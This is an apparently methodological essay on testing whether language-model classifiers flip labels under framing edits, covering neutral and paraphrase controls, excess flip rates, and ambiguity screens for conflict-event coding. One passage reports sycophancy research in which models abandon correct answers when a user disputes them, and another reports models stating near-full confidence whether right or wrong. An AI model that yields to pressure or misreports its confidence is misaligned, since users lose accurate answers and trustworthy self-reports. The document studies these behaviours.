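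The same pattern appears, though less sharply, with larger disturbances. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures, then inserted a passage unrelated to the picture. The flip rate fell as the answer's margin grew, across all the models and question sets in the study.

The evidence on paraphrases is mixed. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three models choices between two options in moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, with paraphrased scenarios as a comparison. They separated flips in which an option's probability moved by less than 15 points from flips with a larger shift. The small-shift flips must start near the boundary, because a change of less than 15 points cannot take an option from above 65% to below 50%. About four-fifths of the paraphrase flips in Llama 3.1 8B were small shifts,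 but only about a fifth of those in the Mistral and Qwen models were. The larger shifts may also have started from small margins, but they suggest that a harmless rewording can change some models' probabilities by a large amount.

Margins show how unsure a model is of its label, not how doubtful the event is, and a model can be unsure about a clear case or sure about a doubtful one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give some idea of how far the two overlap. They ran seven models ten times on 1,400 texts from political science studies, at a temperature of 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided three human coders and on 11% of those on which the coders agreed. Two other models also changed their labels more often on the divisive texts, but four showed no clear difference. When Nakamura and colleagues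 varied the prompt instead, using 64 versions, every model except Mistral 7B changed its labels more often on the divisive texts.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests and recorded the probabilities. The raw scores varied by about the same amount whether a token was likely or unlikely, which supports the formula's assumption that the noise is the same size at every margin. The probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. The four main models, from four companies, had similar amounts of noise. Fu and colleagues infer that some models are steadier than others mainly because more of their probabilities lie near 0 or 1, or because they write shorter answers.

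Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to widen the margin between its two leading tokens, whichever those were. Token flips fell by 35% and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, but the largest disturbance from the hardware stayed the same. So a developer can lower a flip rate by widening this margin, without making the model less sensitive or more accurate.

Whether models differ in their sensitivity to wording is harder to establish. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026), three models decided whether texts, some of them ACLED event notes, described a protest. Between versions of ACLED's definition that differed only in wording, 6.2% of labels changed for Gemma 4 31B, 7.5% for Qwen 3.6 27B and 16.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. These flip rates depend on margins as well as on *s*, so Sonnet may just have had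 more small margins. Sonnet also ran without temperature control, which adds sampling noise that the other two models didn't have.

### Where the formula is too simple

Under ACLED's scheme, an edit can change a label to any of five others. Suppose a report's score for battle is 0.5 higher than its scores for violence against civilians and for explosions/remote violence. If each label's score varies independently and by the same amount, with *s* still equal to 1 for each pair, a neutral edit flips the label about 45% of the time, compared with 31% when there is one close rival. A cue may also raise the score of a label that was in third place. These complications don't affect a weaker result, which *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves for image classifiers with any number of categories. Whatever the shape of the noise, a flip is possible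 only if the margin is no larger than the change in the winning label's score plus the largest change in any other score. A flip at a margin of 3 therefore requires a large change in the scores, but framing may not have caused it.

Rounding noise in particular fits a bell curve poorly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that about half of the disturbances were exactly zero in the 16-bit formats, and that batches of 16, 32 and 64 had identical effects. The size of the disturbance depended on the number format, and for one model it was zero when the texts were 512 tokens long. A researcher who tested only texts of that length would wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

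Symmetry is the assumption that matters most for framing tests. In the experiment with pictures, the irrelevant passages mostly pushed answers towards "no". Wang and colleagues found that the new margin was roughly a fixed multiple of the old one plus a constant. For one model and question set, with positive margins meaning "yes", the multiple was 0.55 and the constant −1.05. A "yes" with a margin of 3 fell to 0.6, a "yes" at 0.5 became a "no", and a "no" at −0.5 became firmer. The "yes" with the larger margin also lost more, which contradicts the assumption of an equal push. If event coding works the same way, a "neutral" edit, such as an added sentence about the weather, could make a model more inclined to choose "battle" on every report.

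## What does a neutral control arm add?

A neutral control arm estimates how many labels would flip after an edit that carries no framing. The researcher edits the same texts in ways that should not affect the label and counts the flips. In the formula, this neutral flip rate is Φ(−*m*/*s*) averaged over the texts. The excess flip rate is the framing flip rate minus the neutral flip rate.

The result depends heavily on the choice of neutral edit. If the neutral edit disturbs a text less than the framing cue does, the excess flip rate still includes some of the model's general instability, which looks like an effect of framing. If the neutral edit changes the text's meaning, the excess will probably be too small.

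### What each control captures

Researchers use four main kinds of control, which the table applies to the report of the raid on the suspected separatist camp.

| Control | Example | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt | The same report again | Random sampling and rounding | Any reaction to changed words |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The town has two markets." at the start | Sampling and rounding, plus the reaction to extra text | Reactions to changes within the account |
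| Uncharged swap | "Monday" becomes "Tuesday" | Sampling and rounding, plus the reaction to one changed word | Reactions to longer edits |
| Matched paraphrase | "outside the town" becomes "near the town" | Sampling and rounding, plus the reaction to a rewording as large as the edit under test | Side effects of the cue's own wording, such as its position or rarity |

Repeating the prompt is the simplest control, and in some systems it produces many flips. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a language model ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, changing nothing between runs. The model made six yes-or-no decisions per case, such as whether to admit the patient. Pairs of runs disagreed on 8.7% of these decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the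 prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

Much of this disagreement comes from random sampling. At a temperature of zero, it disappeared in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and fell from 23.8% to 2.7% in the fourth. Muki and Owolabi used greedy decoding for their prompted models, so repeating their prompts would probably have produced very few flips. Those models still changed some of their labels after a trivial change of wording.

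A related control deletes the phrase under test and leaves everything else in place. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) used it to study how eleven models respond when a user disputes their answer. In the control, the user asks for the answer again without disputing it, and the effect of the dispute is the difference between the two flip rates. The control was necessary because, on some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer about 26% of the time without any pressure. In a framing test, however, deleting "Unprovoked," restores the original report, so the control only repeats the original prompt and can't show what adding a different word would have done.

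An irrelevant sentence tests how the model reacts to added text. Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment." at the start of patients' descriptions of their symptoms. But the sentence stays the same whether the edit under test changes one word or rewrites the whole account. It may also push every answer the same way, as the irrelevant passages did in the experiment with pictures.

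Some researchers check that the control is harmless before they subtract anything. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which studies models that judge research proposals, compares a proposal that has a subtle defect in one field with a sham edit, which rewrites the same field in a similar style without making it worse. It measures how often the judge prefers the clean proposal to the defective one, minus how often the judge prefers the clean one to the sham. In the check, the sham tied with the clean proposal in all 40 comparisons on each of three dimensions. Classifiers of conflict reports are rarely this steady, so the size of their neutral flip rate matters.

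### The swaps in the conflict study

Muki and Owolabi chose uncharged swaps. Their neutral arm has four families, with at most one swap from each family per event.

| Family | Example | What changes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting verbs | "said" becomes "stated" | Almost nothing |
| Weekdays | "Monday" becomes "Tuesday" | The date, which no event type depends on |
| Time connectives | "later" becomes "afterwards" | Almost nothing |
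| Numerals | "two" becomes "three" | A quantity, often the number of deaths |

Unlike the other neutral edits, the numeral swap alters a fact, which would rule it out as a control in some tasks. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), which tests models on mathematics problems, rejects any paraphrase that doesn't keep all the numbers. It treats changing the numbers as a separate kind of edit because doing so changes the right answer.

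Swapping a numeral is less of a problem in event coding, because the death toll doesn't decide the event type. The swap changes the meaning but not the correct label. But a third death makes the raid sound worse. If a model becomes more likely to choose "violence against civilians" as the death toll rises, the swap acts like a weak version of "brutally", and some of the flips in the neutral arm come from the kind of sensitivity the test is supposed to isolate. Numbers can also occasionally change the correct label under the coding rules, because an arrest of four people, unlike one of forty, may not count as a mass arrest.

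The study's examples of neutral edits raise further doubts, because most insert words instead of swapping them. They add "on Tuesday", "afterwards" or "It was stated that" to a report, or turn "arrested opposition members" into "arrested four opposition members". One changes "Military forces shot at protesters" to "Military forces reported shooting at protesters", which makes the military the source of the account. This is close to a provenance cue, the kind of edit the neutral arm is meant to be compared with. The paper doesn't make clear how many neutral trials used swaps and how many used insertions.

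A more general problem is that the neutral swaps change fewer words than some of the framing edits. In a 25-word report, changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" alters 4% of the words, while inserting "Human rights organizations documented that", one of the study's provenance cues, adds five words, or 20%. The swaps are a fair comparison for "brutally" and a reasonable one for "unprovoked", but they probably change too little text to be a good comparison for the longer phrases.

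The neutral flip rate was 12.2% in Cameroon and 4.4% in Nigeria. Muki and Owolabi write that a flip rate well above this baseline can be attributed to the framing under test and not to a general sensitivity to wording. That follows only if neutral and framing edits are otherwise equally disruptive. The short swaps make the baseline too low for long phrases, while the numerals and the hints about sources may make it too high. The published rates don't show which error is larger.

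### Matching the size of the edit

Yang and colleagues measured how the size of a harmless edit affects the flip rate. They had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions at five levels, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B three yes-or-no questions about each patient. Flips rose from 6% at the lowest level to 14% at the highest when the question was whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% when it was whether the patient should visit a clinic or emergency department. The third question, whether the patient needed resources such as laboratory tests, showed no similar rise because the model answered "yes" for almost everyone.

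The rise fits the formula if heavier rewording adds more noise. If every description had the same margin, that margin would be 1.55 times the noise at a flip rate of 6% and 1.08 times the noise at 14%, so the noise would have grown by about 44%. A framing phrase that changes 40% of a short report could therefore produce a considerably higher flip rate than a one-word swap, even if the framing itself had no effect.

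To avoid this, Yang and colleagues build a separate paraphrase for each edited text:

1. Count the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the edited text, and divide it by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original without changing its meaning, while altering the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result, report the measurement back to GPT-5.2, and try again until the share is within half a percentage point of the target, for up to 50 attempts.
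4. If no attempt comes close enough, use the nearest one that does not exceed the target.
5. Run the model under test on the original, the edited text and the paraphrase, and test whether the edit changes the output more than the paraphrase does.

One description is a 58-token question from a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, so the paraphrase also changes one token, describing the ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense".

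Small edits are easy to match. When the target was 5% of tokens or less, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within the tolerance, but only 43 of 196 did when it was above 20%. Some of the larger edits made the text several times longer, which no paraphrase could match. Every paraphrase that missed the tolerance changed too few tokens, because the rule in step 4 is designed to keep paraphrases from changing too many. If an edit has no more effect than its paraphrase, the reason can't be that the paraphrase changed too many tokens. However, a large edit may have more effect than its paraphrase partly because the paraphrase changed too few.

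### What happened to published effects

The clearest example uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Yang and colleagues selected 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant and swapped all the gendered words. As a size-matched control, they paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence in each question. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which generates lengthy reasoning before its answer. The *p*-value in the table is roughly the probability of an excess this large if the two kinds of edit were equally disruptive.

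| Model size | Flips after gender swap | Flips after matched paraphrase | Excess | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |

Without the control, the smaller model looks twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one, but when the control is included, only the larger model shows a statistically significant effect. That effect is small, an excess of 1.4 points, or about 13 of 919 questions. The evidence is also modest, because a *p*-value of 0.04 doesn't pass the stricter threshold usually applied when a study tests two models. A more sensitive measure, based on answer probabilities, did pass it.

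The control made a bigger difference for MedPerturb, a published test of how medical models respond to a patient's gender and style of writing. MedPerturb had found that such edits influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues reused its 100 patient descriptions and its three questions about managing at home, visiting a clinic and needing resources. They edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant words such as "maybe", or adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamation marks. The four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change made 120 tests.

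Only five of the 120 showed a significantly larger change than the matched paraphrase. At the threshold used, about one false alarm would be expected in 240 tests, so the five are unlikely to be pure chance. But they are closely related, since all concern colourful language, the smaller model and either the home or the clinic question. The largest effect was on the home question, where colourful wording flipped 17 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. Gender edits had no significant effect on either model. Colourful wording was among the edits that were hard to match, so its measured excess over the paraphrase may be slightly too large, though half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

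The results depended on the control. On the home question, the excess for colourful wording was 26 points in the smaller model and 10 in the larger when measured against the fixed sentence about the family member, but 17 and 2 when measured against the matched paraphrase. Hesitant wording had several significant effects against the fixed sentence and none against the paraphrase. The two gender edits had no significant effect against either control, which makes that result more convincing.

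DiscrimEval tests whether models discriminate when they make high-stakes decisions about people. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios to compare a 60-year-old white man with 14 alternatives that differed in race, gender or age. Some average shifts were large. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00, and making the person 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. But in both models tested, none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of a matched paraphrase.

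That null result shows that the demographic edits were no more disruptive than paraphrases, but not that the models treated the groups alike, because the tests compare the sizes of the changes and ignore their direction. Suppose the paraphrases raised the log-odds by 1 in half of the scenarios and lowered them by 1 in the other half, while the change of race raised them by 1 in every scenario. The two edits would look much the same in these tests, even though only the change of race would favour a group.

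### Can the method tell a real effect from a null one?

So many null results could mean that the method can't detect any effect. Yang and colleagues tested it on an effect that was certain to exist. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model's answer flipped for 87% of the descriptions and the larger model's for 96%. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points higher than after a paraphrase. All five measures detected the difference.

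To check a case where no effect should exist, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. This edit changes a number, like the numeral swap in the conflict study, but the number has no bearing on the question. The flip rate was no higher than the paraphrase's in either model. One of the ten tests reached the usual 5% threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.046. In simulations with no true effect, an average of 4.3% of tests gave false alarms, close to the expected 5%.

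These checks rule out failure of the method at either extreme. They are weaker evidence that it can detect moderate effects, which framing cues are more likely to have. An experiment on professional biographies offers some reassurance, because the method detected an excess of less than one percentage point with 4,472 texts.

Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with repeated sampling, drawing ten answers to each MedPerturb prompt at a temperature of 0.7. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than repeated sampling could explain. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect did not significantly exceed the paraphrase's on any measure. A researcher who used repeated sampling as the only control would have reported that hesitant wording affected the answers to every question in both models.

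The drop from 14 to two overstates the difference between the controls, because the tests also differ. The first checks whether the answers changed beyond sampling noise, and the second checks whether they changed more than after a paraphrase, which is harder to pass even with a perfect control. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't try to estimate how much of the drop comes from the harder test, but repetition alone is still too weak a control.

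### What subtraction yields

Suppose a framing cue flips 20 labels in 100 and a neutral edit to the same texts flips 12. The excess flip rate is 8%. It is tempting to conclude that framing flipped eight labels and that the other 12 flips were noise, but this holds only if every text that flipped under the neutral edit also flipped under the cue. The two totals allow other possibilities:

| Overlap | Flip under both | Flip only under framing | Flip only under the neutral edit | Never flip |
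|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Partial | 6 | 14 | 6 | 74 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 12 | 68 |

The share that flips only under framing can therefore be anywhere from 8% to 20%. In general, if the framing flip rate is *F* and the neutral flip rate is *N*, the share is at least *F* − *N* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *F* and 1 − *N*. For the smaller model on MedQA, the bounds are 0.8% and 14.9%. Even with such a small excess, there could be many questions on which only the gender swap changed the answer, if the paraphrase changed the answer on nearly as many others.

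Researchers can replace the bounds with an exact count by recording whether each text flipped under the cue, the neutral edit, both or neither. The overlap also affects how strong the evidence is. A sign test uses only the texts that flipped under one edit and not the other, and gives the probability that a fair coin would favour framing at least as heavily. With complete overlap, the split is eight to none, and the probability is 0.4%. With no overlap, the split is 20 to 12, and the probability is 11%. The excess is eight points in both cases, but only the first is good evidence of a difference.

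Yang and colleagues also keep the pairs together, but by resampling. They draw texts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and take both results for each text drawn. They calculate the excess in this new sample and repeat the process 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of samples in which the excess is zero or negative. Muki and Owolabi use tests designed for unrelated samples to compare total rates, and their tables don't show which events flipped under both kinds of edit. Readers can work out only bounds on the number of such events from the totals, and only where both edits cover the same events.

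Even an exact count applies only to the two edits that the researcher happened to use. For example, a report with a margin of 0.5 and noise of 1 flips after 31% of neutral edits. If the noise from one neutral edit is independent of the noise from another, the chance that the report flips under edit A but not under edit B is 0.31 × 0.69, or 21%. If the researcher calls edit A a framing cue, about a fifth of such reports will seem to flip "only under framing" even though the framing has no effect. The excess avoids this error on average, because such reports are equally likely to flip only under the neutral edit.

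Using several neutral edits per text makes a single flip more informative. In this example, the report's label stays the same after one neutral edit 69% of the time, but it stays the same through all ten only 2.4% of the time if the noise is independent. A label that holds through ten neutral edits and then changes when "brutally" appears is therefore much harder to dismiss as noise. The change still doesn't prove bias-related instability, because the event may be a close call or the word may carry information.

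Sampling creates another difficulty. If a model picks its answers at random, a real effect can almost vanish from the flip rate. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the model labels the original report as violence against civilians, and *p*₁ the probability after the edit, with battle as the only alternative. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average disagreement between repeated runs + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

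where the average covers repeated runs of the original and repeated runs of the edited text. Suppose "unprovoked" raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Two runs of the original disagree 50% of the time, and two runs of the edited report disagree 48% of the time, an average of 49%. The expected flip rate is 50%. A shift of ten percentage points in the model's behaviour has produced an excess of one point.

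Even when a cue affects the labels, the flip rate can equal or fall below the rate at which repeated runs of the original disagree. For example, if the cue raises the probability of one of two labels from 60% to 80%, the flip rate is 44%, but two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating both versions, and they warn that a flip rate no higher than the noise level isn't evidence that a model is fair.

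The excess can also change because the control rate has changed. In one experiment, Huang and Zhang attributed to each model an answer that it would not usually give, sometimes with a written justification. With more justification, the models were less likely to drop the answer when a user simply asked again, but about as likely to drop it when the user disputed it. The excess therefore grew, although the models gave in to pressure no more often. Anyone who reports an excess should also give both rates.

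### When the control is too strict

The main objection to using paraphrases as neutral controls is that they may change a text's meaning. Some label flips would then be reasonable responses to the new content, so the neutral flip rate would be too high and a real framing effect might not exceed it.

One of Yang and colleagues' example paraphrases supports the objection. It is the control for a long, colourful rewrite of the question about sneezing. To change enough tokens, GPT-5.2 added that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and had the patient ask whether to "consider this urgent". Neither addition is in the original, and both could affect whether a model recommends a visit to a clinic. The paraphrase for the gender swap only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly", which is much less likely to change the recommendation. So the objection is stronger against the null results for hesitant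 and colourful wording than against those for gender.

A second language model may not catch such problems. *SPARTA* (2025) uses paraphrased instructions to test models that pick out objects in pictures. It found that language models often approved paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. To fix this, it gave the judging model stricter instructions, accepted only paraphrases with the top score, and added filters for changes in meaning and punctuation.

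Yang and colleagues accept that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, and that altered meanings make their test conservative. They respond that a null result should be read as "indistinguishable from the baseline" and not as the absence of an effect. This reading is fair, but it narrows what they can claim. The MedPerturb tests on 100 descriptions gave no good evidence that models react to a patient's gender beyond their reaction to rewording, but this doesn't show that the models ignore gender.

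With so few texts, only a fairly large effect can be detected. The threshold for each MedPerturb test was a *p*-value of about 0.004. To reach it on a sign test, a gender swap would have to flip at least eight labels that the paraphrase did not, even if no labels flipped under the paraphrase alone, so the test would miss a real excess of five percentage points.

A paraphrase control for conflict reports would need tighter rules than "keep the meaning", because replacing "raided" with "clashed at", or "men" with "villagers", could change an event's ACLED category. The rules in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* are a useful model because they forbid adding or removing entities and include an automatic check on numbers. For event coding, the rules would also need to protect the actors, the violent verbs, the weapons and anything that indicates whether the victims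 were armed. Coders could then label the original and the paraphrase separately, as they would for a framing cue. These restrictions leave less text to reword, so long cues may have no good matching paraphrase, and researchers may have to test shorter cues.

A null result also doesn't make a model reliable. On MedQA, the smaller model still changed about one answer in seven when the patient's gender changed. The paraphrase result shows that a fix aimed only at gender would probably leave most of the problem in place.

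## Can close calls be separated from clear-cut events?

A neutral control arm shows how often a model changes its labels after any edit, but not whether the events in the test were close calls. Muki and Owolabi expect flips on close calls but treat a flip on a clear-cut event as a sign of bias, so they gave each event an ambiguity score and ran their framing test only on events with low scores. The reasoning is sensible, but the score depends heavily on the models under test, and close calls can easily get low scores. Trained coders are a better way to find close calls, at least in a test of a few hundred events.

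### The event ambiguity score

The ambiguity score runs from 0 to 1. Disagreement between the models' labels makes up 35% of it, low confidence 25%, the spread of confidence across models 20%, and signs of ambiguity in the text 20%. Events below 0.3 count as low ambiguity, those from 0.3 to just under 0.6 as medium, and the rest as high. The textual part is based on features of reports that fall between battles and violence against civilians, such as an unidentified attacker. Muki and Owolabi give the models' behaviour four times as much weight as the text because they consider it better evidence of difficulty than surface words. They compare the models to crowd workers, who tend to disagree more on hard items.

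Entropy measures the disagreement. It is zero when all the models choose the same label and rises as their choices spread out. If five of six models choose one label and the sixth chooses another, the entropy is

−(5/6 × ln 5/6 + 1/6 × ln 1/6) = 0.45.

This figure needs rescaling to fit between 0 and 1, and Muki and Owolabi don't say how they did that. A common method is to divide by the logarithm of the number of categories, which Singh and Pakrashi (2026) do for image labels in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* If Muki and Owolabi did the same, the disagreement term is 0.45/ln 6, or 0.25, which adds 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.088 to the score.

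The table completes the calculation for an event with the most ambiguous text possible, assuming that every model reports a confidence of 0.95 and that "low confidence" means 1 minus the average.

| Part of the score | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between labels (five to one) | 0.25 | 35% | 0.088 |
| Low confidence | 0.05 | 25% | 0.013 |
| Spread of confidence | 0 | 20% | 0 |
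| Signs of ambiguity in the text | 1 | 20% | 0.200 |
| Total | | | 0.30 |

Even this event barely reaches the medium band. An even split between two labels would add 0.135 instead of 0.088, and disagreement alone can't bring an event's score to 0.3 unless the six models choose at least five different labels. If all six agree with a confidence of 0.95, the total is at most 0.21, however doubtful the text is. The report of the raid on the suspected separatist camp would therefore count as low ambiguity if every model confidently labelled it a battle.

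### Three events with the same split

For each country, Muki and Owolabi list 20 events on which their models disagreed. Three of these events, described here from the study's abridged reports, have the five-to-one split from the calculation.

| Event | ACLED's label | The models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Security forces killed two separatists in Kumbo, Cameroon | Violence against civilians | Five violence against civilians, one battle |
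| Troops ambushed a militia in Giwa, Nigeria, killed two and recovered weapons | Battle | Five battle, one violence against civilians |
| A cult group killed four rivals in Kuchibena, Nigeria | Battle | Five violence against civilians, one riot |

The three events have the same disagreement term but little else in common. The Kumbo killing looks like a close call, since the abridged report, like the one about the raid, doesn't mention whether the dead men were armed or able to fight back. The ambush in Giwa is a clear-cut battle, and the dissenting model was Gemma. Gemma was the only dissenter on nine of the 20 Nigerian events, labelling all nine as violence against civilians, though ACLED codes eight of them as battles. These splits show a tendency in Gemma's labelling and very little about the events. In the Kuchibena case, no model chose ACLED's label, so the near-agreement is a shared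 error.

The models split more evenly on some of the disputed events. When soldiers killed three former separatists in Balikumbat, three models chose battle and three chose violence against civilians. Muki and Owolabi traced the errors on 20 events, which they describe as low-ambiguity events on which the models disagreed. These are probably the 20 Cameroonian events on the list. If so, the Balikumbat killings passed the screen for low ambiguity even though the models were evenly split.

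### Models as judges of their own test

The screen is circular because it selects events partly by using the models that the framing test evaluates. Suppose bias makes one model uncertain about 20 of 100 clear-cut events, and a framing cue flips its label on half of those 20 and none of the others. Its flip rate on clear-cut events is 10%. But its uncertainty also raises the ambiguity scores of those 20 events. If the screen removes 16 of them as a result, 84 events remain, with about two flips among them. The measured flip rate falls to 2.4% because the screen has removed most of the instability that the test was meant to find.

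With the published weights, one uncertain model rarely moves an event above 0.3, so this loss was probably small in the conflict study. A more likely problem is that the screen was too lenient, since the 12.2% neutral flip rate in Cameroon comes from events that had passed it. Neutral edits are most likely to flip a label when the model scores another label almost as high, so many of these supposedly clear events were probably close calls for the models.

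The screen is weaker still because the prompted models write their own confidence figures. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. All four prompted models in the conflict study are in this size range. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which tested Gemma 3 4B among others, found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities that the models gave to their answers. The worst failures came when a model's probabilities were widely spread but its stated confidence was high, which is the case an ambiguity screen most needs to detect.

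On all 40 disputed events in the conflict study, at least one model had a confidence of 1.0. If every model reports nearly full confidence, the two parts of the score that depend on confidence, which make up 45% of the total, add almost nothing. If the figures vary, the models may just be using the scale differently. Muki and Owolabi compared confidence with accuracy and found that in Cameroon, Llama's answers had a 15% chance of being right when its confidence was below 0.8. In Nigeria, Mistral's answers were almost never right unless its confidence was above 0.75. They warn that a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing for every model, yet 20% of their score treats differences in confidence between models as a sign of ambiguity.

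### When models agree on the wrong label

Models also make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

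Models are most likely to share an error when a category has a technical meaning. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked three models to diagnose why pupils had given wrong answers in mathematics lessons. Kappa was between 0.76 and 0.78 for each pair of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the labels two researchers had agreed on. The models concluded too often that a pupil had misunderstood a concept. Each had the full codebook and 17 worked examples, so missing definitions don't explain the gap.

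The prompted models in the conflict study had no definitions. When militants looted two houses in Waza, in northern Cameroon, all four labeled the event violence against civilians, and when soldiers defused a bomb in Kumba, all four labeled it explosions and remote violence. ACLED codes both as strategic developments. The two models fine-tuned on ACLED's data got both right. A screen based only on the four prompted models would have shown perfect agreement on two wrong labels, and an edit that flipped one of those labels might have corrected it.

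Adding the fine-tuned models exposes such errors, but it also makes a clear-cut event look ambiguous. The four-to-two split on the looting shows only that four models didn't apply the rule. The six labels also aren't independent, because AfroConfliLLAMA is a version of Llama and both fine-tuned models learned from the same events.

### Doubt about the event and doubt in the model

The ambiguity score mixes two kinds of uncertainty that statisticians distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, such as a report that doesn't mention whether the victims were armed, and a better model can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and more training or clearer instructions can reduce it. Muki and Owolabi treat ambiguity as aleatoric and framing effects on clear-cut events as epistemic, and they want to screen out the ambiguity to study the framing effects.

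But the largest part of their score measures disagreement between models, which the usual method counts as epistemic uncertainty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this method splits the uncertainty of a group of models into the average uncertainty of its members, which is aleatoric, and the disagreement between them.

Suppose six models read the raid report. In one case, each assigns a 50% probability to battle and 50% to violence against civilians. In another, three assign 99% to battle and the other three assign 99% to violence against civilians. The average prediction is 50–50 in both cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in both. In the first case, all of it comes from uncertainty within each model's prediction. In the second, only 0.08 bits do, and the other 0.92 come from disagreement between the models. The disagreement term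 in the ambiguity score uses labels instead of probabilities, so it can miss the first kind of uncertainty. If every model assigns 51% to battle, for example, all six labels are the same, and only the other parts of the score can reveal the uncertainty.

The standard reading, that disagreement between models reflects epistemic uncertainty, isn't fully reliable either. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite a proof that measures based on a group of models are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. So where some events are ambiguous, disagreement between models could reflect either kind of uncertainty.

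Disagreement among models may be a rough sign of ambiguity, and the best evidence for this comes from political texts. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 studies, answering one yes-or-no question per study. They measured the models' disagreement on a scale from 0, when all agree, to 0.5, when they divide evenly. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that the coders labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. For comparison, two dissenters out of 13 would give 0.26. The gap was nearly as large in the other seven studies.

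The results for images are less encouraging. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight models to recognise facial expressions in photographs that up to ten people had labelled. The models disagreed on 19% of the photographs that the human raters agreed on and 54% of those that divided them. Their disagreement was therefore somewhat informative, but they were still unanimous on the other 46% of the divisive photographs. In a second set, of animals and vehicles, half of all the images divided the raters but not the models. That figure exaggerates the problem, because one stray vote among about 50 raters was enough to break unanimity.

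Event coding is closer to the political texts, but Nakamura and colleagues used twice as many models as the conflict study, including much larger ones. Measures that rely on a single small model may do worse. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used six measures of uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to try to identify ambiguous questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measures scored 0.54 or 0.55 on a set of questions designed to study ambiguity. The model's internal activations scored 0.71 to 0.73, so they contained some information about ambiguity that barely showed in the answers.

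### Asking trained coders

Human disagreement is a more direct sign of a close call, provided that the coders know the codebook and work separately. Settling the disagreements takes time, however. In a study by Cohn and colleagues, two researchers who had already labelled more than 500 practice items together each labelled 100 new ones. They disagreed on 29 and needed about 90 minutes to settle them against the codebook, or roughly three minutes per dispute.

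For a framing test, disputed events can be separated by how the coders settle them. An event is clear-cut if a rule resolves the dispute, as when one coder had forgotten that looting is a strategic development. It is a close call if the coders can settle the dispute only by guessing whether the dead men were armed.

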